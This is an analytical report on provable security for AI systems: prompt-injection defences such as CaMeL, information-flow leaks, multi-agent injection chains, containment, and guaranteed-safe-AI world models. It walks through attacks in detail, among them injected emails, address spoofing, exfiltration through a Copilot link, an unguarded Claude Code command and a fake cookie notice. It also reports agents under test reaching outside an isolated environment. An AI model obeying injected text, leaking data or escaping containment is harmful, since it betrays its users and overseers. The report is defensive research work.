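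Some properties, such as differential privacy, have no test dataset. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a model about a single person in its training data, usually by adding noise during training. One of the vulnerable schemes proves in zero knowledge that the provider added the right amount. But if the provider has copied one person's record many times, noise calculated for one record is too weak to protect that person, and the proof still succeeds. Fresh test data would not help, because the provider chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the provider could not pass off copies as different people's records, but they leave an efficient design and a proof of its security to future work.

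## Language-model agents: guarantees built around an unpredictable component

A language-model agent takes actions through tools such as an email client, a web browser or a command line, whereas an image classifier only gives an answer. The agent is a program that passes a user's request to a language model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, returns the result to the model and repeats this until the task is done. Users want a guarantee that outsiders cannot direct the agent's actions.

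### Prompt injection

Suppose Alice has such an agent, and Ivan sends her an email instructing it to forward all her messages to him. Willison (2025) uses a case like this in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* to explain prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. This can happen because the model receives Alice's request, Ivan's email and everything else as a single stream of text.

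Buffer overflows can likewise make a computer run an attacker's data as a program. To prevent this, processors let the operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, would like an equivalent for language models but point out that agents often have to follow instructions they come across. For example, an agent may learn to use a tool by following its manual. Whether an instruction is harmful depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task.

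### Nothing to prove the model against

The seL4 team could prove the kernel's code correct because they had a precise statement of what it should do. For language models, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), no formal specification exists of which actions to allow after which events. Developers can train a model not to forward private mail, but training only makes forwarding less likely and doesn't guarantee that it won't happen. Christodorescu and colleagues ask whether anyone could build memory protection on hardware that enforced it only with some probability. A model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still complies with 1%, which an attacker can exploit.

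They add that every provable defence rests on a security assumption, such as that large numbers are hard to factor or that attackers cannot tamper with a particular component. For agents, they write, "it is unclear what the security assumption could be". This is true of any argument that relies on the model's behaviour. Designers can partly avoid the difficulty by basing the argument on the system around the model and assuming as little as possible about what the model will do.

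Many defences rely on the model's behaviour. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants attacks in the data they read. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but when the researchers searched for attacks that worked against each defence, the rate rose above 95% for both. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study whose attacks got past all eight defences it tried. Training and filtering can still reduce the number of successful attacks considerably, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes, but a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of how well a defence will work against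 an attacker who adapts.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the other approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to divide the work between two models. This report calls them the planner, which never sees untrusted text, and the reader, which reads untrusted text but has no tools.

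Suppose Alice asks: "Find Bob's new address in my inbox and send him the minutes of the board meeting." The planner writes a short program:

> emails = read_inbox()
>
> address = ask_reader("Find Bob's new address", emails)
>
> minutes = read_file("board minutes")
>
> send_email(address, minutes)

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. The argument for its security, pieced together from later descriptions by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, has the usual four steps:

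1. System model: the planner sees only Alice's request and descriptions of the tools. The reader can only return a value, such as an address. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.
2. Threat model: the attacker can write anything in emails, web pages and other untrusted sources. He cannot change Alice's request, the system's own instructions or the output of tools that the designers trust.
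3. Assumptions: the interpreter works correctly, and every value carries the right labels. The policies forbid what Alice would want them to forbid.
4. Asserted property: untrusted text cannot add an action to the program, and no tool call violates a policy.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the first half of this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs without violating it. The argument assumes that the reader may return any value, so it does not depend on the reader resisting injection. With this conservative model, the designers do not need to specify the reader's behaviour.

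If Ivan's email says to forward every message, the reader may follow the instruction, but it cannot send anything and the program has no forwarding step. A more effective attack is for Ivan to write that Bob has a new address, and give one that Ivan controls. The reader then returns that address, and the program, running exactly as the planner wrote it, sends the minutes there. Only a policy can stop this, such as one that forbids taking a recipient's address from an untrusted email. But Bob's real address is also in an email, so the same policy would block Alice's request.

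Some requests let the contents of a document determine what the agent does. If Alice tells her agent to pay whatever debts are listed in a file, anyone who can edit the file can choose the payee. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers placed a case of this kind outside their threat model. An attacker can also get false statements into a summary, because the model writing it has to rely on the source text.

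### Security and lost usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in its original AgentDojo evaluation, with comparable performance on the tasks. Later tests support the finding on attacks but not the one on task performance. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks using two language models, first without the policies and then with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) covers the whole benchmark.

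| Test | Policies | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| Whole benchmark, *SecureClaw* | CaMeL run through an adapter | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |

Both teams were promoting their own systems, and the adapter in the last row may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks. The 48 banking runs cover only 16 tasks, each repeated three times. Still, Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with and without its policies, and the policies reduced the number of tasks it completed by nearly half with both models. None of these rows shows an agent without any protection. Christodorescu and colleagues cite tests, including AgentDojo, in which adding a different policy system, Progent,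 reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%.

Separating the planner from the reader accounts for most of the security. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 combinations of banking task and attack and found that in 97 of them, the attack could not succeed using only actions that the task might need. For example, an attack that needs a payment fails when Alice has asked only for a summary of her spending. High scores on the benchmark are therefore weaker evidence about the policies than they seem.

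Two of the attacks that succeeded with the policies off came from this supposedly easy group. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so text in the file could trigger any of them. Control-flow integrity technically still held, because every action was already in the program, but it no longer protected the user.

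### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL came without a proof that its interpreter tracks information correctly, and its designers called formalisation a crucial direction for further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warned early on that the restricted version of Python in which the planner writes makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult. Garby and colleagues then found leaks. One is a variant of a trick from the 1970s. In essence, it works like this:

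> rich = True; tmp = True
>
> if balance > limit: tmp = False
>
> if tmp: rich = False
>
> if rich: send an email

The program sends the email only if the balance is above the limit, so the email reveals that the balance is above it. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. When the balance is high, the program skips the branch that changes "rich", so that variable stays public and the interpreter allows the email.

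CaMeL can also leak information through a side channel. When a program fails, the planner writes a new one, in a loop that the interpreter does not track. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Timing is a similar channel in seL4, whose secrecy proof does not cover it.

Neither leak lets Ivan's email rewrite Alice's program, and a planner given only an honest request is unlikely to write the program above. A third fault is more worrying in ordinary use. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, which programs do all the time, the interpreter treats the value as trusted.

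Garby and colleagues replaced the restricted Python with a small language of their own and gave a machine-checked proof that its interpreter tracks information correctly. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with its policies on, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved a file whose contents the agent was supposed to follow when making a payment. The agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so comparing their results is not quite fair. It also lets the planner endorse untrusted data, which means declaring in advance that the program may use the data for a sensitive purpose. The two models they tested without endorsement completed 30 and 26 tasks instead of 36 and 31.

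### Several agents, and agents that click

CaMeL's argument assumes that the user's request contains no text from an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this fails when agents give one another work. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on the messaging service Slack:

1. A database agent fetched the records, in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address.
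2. A coordinating agent had its reader summarise the records, then put the summary into a request to a third agent, which could send messages.
3. The third agent's planner treated that request as its user's own words, planted instruction included, and added the email to its program.

Each agent followed a program unaltered by any text it treated as untrusted, but untrusted text still altered the program that the system as a whole followed. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data from untrusted sources through a separate channel that the next planner never reads. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the fix. The 0.2% probably understates the problem, because an attacker who knew how the agents were connected would target the boundary between them.

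*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks.

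An attacker can still mislead the reader about what is on the screen and so steer the program into a branch of the attacker's choosing. In one of the researchers' attacks, an advertisement imitated the cookie notice that the program expected to close. Policies help little here, because an interpreter can check the recipient of an email, but the coordinates of a click don't show whether it will log the user in or delete a file. The researchers tried checking the reader's answers against the page's code and against a second model, and found attacks on both methods.

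### Who writes the policies

The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The right policy would allow the agent only to open that issue and write one comment. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and it may already have read untrusted text.

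Many sensible rules are also hard to state formally. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example "do not share sensitive data". What counts as sensitive depends on the context. A language model could translate such rules into formal ones, but the guarantee would then depend on an unpredictable component again. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the policy for each task.

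CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it cannot easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as that the agent must close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it with CaMeLoT, which checks the planner's program before the agent does anything. CaMeLoT translates the program into a small state machine and searches it with a model checker, the kind of tool Lowe used on the Needham–Schroeder protocol. If the model checker finds a violation, the planner gets the counterexample and tries again. The method treats a loop as if it might run any number of times, so it rejects some safe programs. CaMeLoT can enforce more kinds of rules than CaMeL, but somebody still has to decide what the rules are.

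### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalises from designs like CaMeL and argues that engineers should treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. They should assume nothing about its behaviour and have separate software check every action against a policy. The trusted computing base then includes that software, the policy and the operating system, but not the model.

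The evidence is a review of eleven attacks on commercial agents. Christodorescu and colleagues, largely the same group, had described the attacks earlier. In one attack, an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot contained a hidden instruction. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant searched for private data and hid it in a link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked. In another, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running one that its developers had overlooked. The review classifies all eleven attacks as failures to control where information goes, and at least six also as cases where an agent had more privileges than it needed.

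The review gives good evidence that established security principles describe the failures well, but weaker evidence that applying them would have prevented the attacks, because it analyzes the attacks in hindsight and doesn't test the principles experimentally. Christodorescu and colleagues admit that their remedies for the Copilot attack, filtering the output and asking for human approval, give only incomplete guarantees.

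The argument for containment requires the trusted software to withstand deliberate attack by the model, so it is only as strong as the least secure service the model can reach. A common objection is that a capable enough model will break out of any confinement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached outside systems from an environment that was meant to be isolated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete application of the principles rather than to an inherent limit on containment.

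### Security as a game

Villa and colleagues propose to define security for AI systems the way cryptographers define it for encryption, through games like the left-or-right game used for SSH. They start with a predicate φ, a test that is true when the system's result is acceptable for the request and context. If Alice asks for a summary of her unread emails, φ is true of a fair summary and false of a result produced by following an instruction in one of the emails.

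In the completeness game, any efficient procedure with no access to the model chooses a request and a context. The system is p-complete if its result satisfies φ with probability at least p. In the security game, an attacker tries to make φ false. The definition lists the powers he may have, such as seeing the model's internals, sending it queries, or adding text to its training data or to what it reads. His advantage is

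> Adv = P(the attacker makes φ false) − (1 − p)

If p is 0.95 and an attacker gets an unacceptable result 30% of the time, the attacker's advantage is 0.30 − (1 − 0.95) = 0.25. The system is secure to level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

The two numbers must be interpreted together. An agent that obeyed every injected instruction would have a p close to zero, because the completeness game allows contexts such as an email containing an instruction. An attacker could then gain little advantage, so the agent would count as secure.

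Villa and colleagues also prove that if one model produces results that meet one criterion and another reliably rejects those that fail a second, the combination meets both. Designers can therefore study the two parts separately, as cryptographers do, but the theorem assumes that each part is already secure.

In cryptography, such chains of reasoning end at a well-studied problem, such as breaking the cipher in the SSH proofs. Nobody has an equivalent problem for language models. Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable", so no program can decide who has won the game. Researchers can use the definition to specify the attacker exactly and to compare designs. To measure a real agent's advantage, they would have to replace φ with human judgement or a narrower test such as AgentDojo's.

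## Guaranteed safe AI: a proof that needs a model of the world

CaMeL can stop an agent from emailing a stranger, but it cannot check whether the medical advice in an email to a friend is dangerous. That depends on what the friend does with the advice and how her body reacts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) seek guarantees about such effects. They ask developers to prove, using a mathematical model of the world in which an AI system acts, that the system will keep the risk of harm below a stated limit. They consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems, noting that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

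### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a program that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

In the formal definition, the AI is a policy π, a rule that chooses each action from everything the AI has observed and done so far. The specification ψ gives each combination of a policy and a world model m a value between 0 and 1:

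> ψ(π, m)

The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if the value is in a permitted range. For example, the value might be the highest probability under the model that the system injures someone within a year, and the permitted range might be anything below one in a million.

For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If the designers know the odds, the set contains one distribution. If they have no basis for choosing among several, they include them all, and the verifier has to allow for the worst one. Economists call the second case Knightian uncertainty.

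The parts correspond to the four steps as follows:

| Step | Equivalent in guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|
| System model | The policy and the world model |
| Threat model | The part of the world model that describes what other people, including attackers, may do |
| Assumptions | The real world does nothing that the world model rules out; the verifier and the hardware work correctly |
| Asserted property | The safety specification, usually with a probability |

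The world model has to extend beyond the AI's own code because harm happens outside the computer. A proof about code alone can show how the system's inputs determine its outputs, but not what those outputs cause. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification could rule out certain design errors in that computer, but it didn't prove that the rover would land safely. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where feasible.

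"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. Near the bottom is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up are causal models that human experts have fully audited, followed by models formally verified against the laws of physics. The top level has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Few useful properties are that robust. "The controller never requests more than two units of insulin an hour" could hold in every possible world, but "the patient's blood sugar never falls too low" could not.

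### An insulin pump

Suppose a neural network controls an insulin pump for a woman with diabetes. Every five minutes it receives her blood glucose level from a sensor and requests a dose. Insulin lowers glucose, and too much of it can make her lose consciousness. The designers want to prove that her glucose never falls below 4 millimoles per litre within five hours of a dose. Their world model has three limits, with figures invented for this example:

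- The sensor is wrong by at most 1.
- Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 3 in total, and stops working within five hours.
- Exercise and all other causes together lower glucose by at most 2 in any five hours.

A small program between the network and the pump allows a dose of u units only if

> G − 1 − 2 − 3(I + u) ≥ 4

G is the sensor reading, and I is all the insulin the pump has given in the past five hours, counted as if none of it had worked yet. If G is 10 and I is 0.4, the program allows at most 0.6 units.

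The proof starts with any moment within five hours of a dose and looks back to the last dose before it. When the program allowed that dose, the true glucose level was at least G − 1. The pump has given no more insulin since, so insulin has lowered the level by at most 3(I + u) and everything else by at most 2. The level is therefore still at least 4.

The designers can prove this without knowing anything about the neural network, just as CaMeL's designers assume nothing about the reader. The model is also conservative, since it counts old insulin in full and leaves out the effect of meals.

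A pump that never gave insulin would satisfy the same property, but the patient would become dangerously ill from high glucose. The designers need a second property that sets an upper limit on glucose, and to prove it they have to assume a limit on how much she eats.

They also have to decide which patients the model covers. For one proof to cover all patients, they must replace the 3 with the figure for the most sensitive patient, say 10. At a glucose reading of 10, the program would then allow only 0.3 units in five hours instead of 1, which would do little for someone whose glucose falls by 1 per unit. Measuring each patient's sensitivity and proving the property for that patient alone gives a more useful pump, but the proof then depends on the measurement.

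Some events, such as the patient running a marathon or injecting extra insulin by hand, break any reasonable limit. If the designers widened the limits to include such cases, the pump would hardly ever give a dose, so the model has to leave some events out.

### When the model fails during use

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for events outside the world model. Software compares what happens with what the model allows and disables the AI if the two disagree. They note that switching off is often unsafe, for instance in a moving car, so a trustworthy backup has to take over and bring the system to a safe state.

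The pump's monitor could stop the insulin whenever glucose fell faster than the model allows. This would help, but insulin already in the body would keep working. If the patient's glucose has dropped to 5 during a long run and one unit has yet to act, stopping the pump may still leave her at 2. The backup would have to raise her glucose or get someone to help her. A monitor that relies on the same sensor as the controller also can't detect when that sensor is wrong, which is why Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors.

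Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for those steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

> (1 − ε)^n

The pump makes 105,120 decisions a year. For the formula to give 99% confidence over that time, ε can be at most about one in ten million. The formula is pessimistic, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But hardly anyone could have evidence for such a small ε, and the formula for arguments that may be unsound has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but the risks of successive periods add up unless the new verification reveals errors in the model.

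### An assistant that never contributes to serious harm

For the pump, harm meant one measurable number falling below a limit. A general-purpose assistant produces text, which a reader may act on years later or pass to someone else. A guarantee that the assistant never contributes to serious harm would need a definition of harm and a model of everyone who might use the text.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice and concede that guaranteeing this would take a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes, which is also difficult.

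An appendix to the proposal offers a starting definition of harm. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a student asks the assistant how to grow bacteria, and two years later she uses the answer in an attack. Whether the answer caused harm depends on whether she would otherwise have found the method in a library. Designers also have to choose the default, which could be a world without the assistant or one in which the assistant refuses only suspicious requests. The definition identifies these questions but leaves designers to answer them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe applying it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

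Designers could use a simpler substitute, such as a rule that no answer may name a listed pathogen. This rule might track harm quite well in ordinary conversations, but an AI that searches hard for helpful answers within it may find ones that describe a pathogen without naming it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that specifications for powerful AI systems may have to be highly accurate.

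One of their replies is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can require a car to keep its distance from pedestrians. This works well for cars but helps less with assistants, because nobody has an equivalent of distance for them.

They also reply that the difficulty is not unique to their approach, since most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is fair, but a developer who trains a model on examples of good behaviour does not claim to have proved anything, whereas a proof from a bad specification may persuade people to trust a system they would otherwise have watched.

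### Modelling people and biology

Critics also doubt that anyone can build the world model. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says some of these proposals need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell, which is far simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus may take years to show its effects.

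Among several answers, Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people by listing everything each person might do, without predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to check every possibility. This is the conservative approach again, and it suits a robot that must not hit anyone, whichever way they walk. It fails for an assistant, because if readers may do anything with an answer, almost every useful answer could contribute to harm and the verifier would reject it.

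Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the verifier use many models where scientists disagree, each weighted by how well it fits the data. If models with 5% of the total weight predict that a new drug is poisonous, the calculated risk is about 5%, and the system can refuse to recommend the drug. The guarantee gets weaker when scientists know less, as it should. But the calculated risk may be far too low if none of the included models contains the real mechanism by which the drug does harm.

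They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans to seize control would need to predict the world reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to show that no plan works, while an attacker has to find only one that does and can correct it along the way. For example, knowing one way to make people ill takes much less biology than showing that a molecule is safe for everybody.

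Proponents' most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model makes explicit, so anyone who thinks the modelling is impossible should also doubt the alternatives. The seL4 and SSH cases support writing assumptions down, since researchers could trace later attacks to particular assumptions. But these cases don't show that anyone can write down an adequate model of a human body.

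Restricting the task avoids much of the difficulty. The proposal's near-term goals include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". A machine that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of biology, because the property concerns strings of letters. The proposal also describes a system that would reject any sequence usable for producing a pathogen, including new ones. Its designers would need to know how molecular structure relates to disease. A customer could easily mistake the guarantee about listed sequences for the guarantee about all pathogens.

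### Measuring the starting point

Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. In 2024 researchers at Google and elsewhere published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map used 1.4 petabytes of data, and people had proofread only a few hundred of its roughly 57,000 cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. Physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells. They propose inferring this state from observations and allowing generously for uncertainty.

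Allowing for uncertainty works for the pump because the designers need one number, know roughly how far off it may be and can subtract the error. It works less well when a small difference in the starting state changes the outcome completely, as when a slight change in a protein determines whether a virus can enter a cell. If the measurements are consistent with both outcomes, a conservative verifier has to assume the worse one.

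### Whether the proof is about this machine

A proof is about a design, so a buyer also needs to know that her machine was built to that design and hasn't been altered since. She cannot inspect a chatbot that runs on somebody else's server. Proponents hope that proofs will let parties who distrust each other, such as rival countries, check each other's systems. Critics reply that this would also require intrusive and continuing physical inspections.

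Dalrymple and colleagues propose to start with simple hardware that engineers can prove compliant from physics, including devices that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them, and to build larger systems from these parts. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, accepts that an outside party needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the actual system. She lists confidential computing among the existing fields relevant to this problem and says that adapting them needs further work. The memory attacks of 2025 and 2026, which let a compromised machine pass attestation, show that much of this work remains.

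### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Ammann directs the programme, and Dalrymple was its first director. It originally aimed to build a gatekeeper, which would release an AI's output only after checking it against a world model and a specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a plan for companies to use the gatekeeper in products for fields such as energy networks.

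In one project, Oxford engineers wanted AI agents to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Britain's power grid (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Grid operators had not adopted the technique because nobody could guarantee its safety. The Oxford team planned to write safety specifications, test problems and software for comparing solutions.

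Ammann writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be out of reach. A promising alternative is a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function. In its simplest form, this is a formula V that gives every state of the grid a number, which is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, such that

> V(next state) < V(current state)

whenever the grid is away from the desired state. A disturbed grid can then never drift further away as measured by V, because V would have to rise. An AI can do the difficult work of finding V, and a small, trusted program can check it. But the next state in the formula comes from a model of the grid, so a certificate makes the proof easier and leaves the model as good or bad as it was.

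ARIA changed the programme substantially within two years. It had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine-learning part, but it cancelled the competition for that funding and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway.

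It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though existing ones continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this was because rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally capable AI without one. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

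The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects in that field, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises £2.5–3.5 million per team for further projects. In the call for proposals, ARIA asks for software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack the software. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran on dedicated wires now run over the internet.

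The programme has moved towards the part of the proposal its critics find most plausible, although neither ARIA nor Ammann says that world models proved too difficult, and Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Firewall designers have to model data packets and what an attacker can send, which is far easier than modelling a patient.

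### Results so far

In its accounts of the programme up to autumn 2026, ARIA reports no AI system in use with a proved guarantee about its effects on the physical world. The supply-chain project it features has moved beyond planning. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and is working with companies to build and test products.

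The clearest related result concerns ordinary software. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents, working with a human team, wrote a proof about the messaging app Signal's encryption library. About 1.2 million lines cover the protocol's mathematics. Another 5.3 million connect the mathematics to the compiled program, so the proof does not rely on the compiler. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* describes a four-week trial that covered parts of the protocol and found no new flaws. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, verification failed, which is some evidence that the specification is strict enough to be useful.

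The result concerns code that people use, and it supports the proponents' claim that AI can greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. The guarantee is about an encryption library, not the AI system that helped write the proof. The model covers the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and the behaviour of Linux processes, but not what happens to a user when someone reads her messages over her shoulder. AI agents also drafted the definitions of the processor's instructions, and a proof checker would not detect an omission there like the missing flag in seL4's hardware model.
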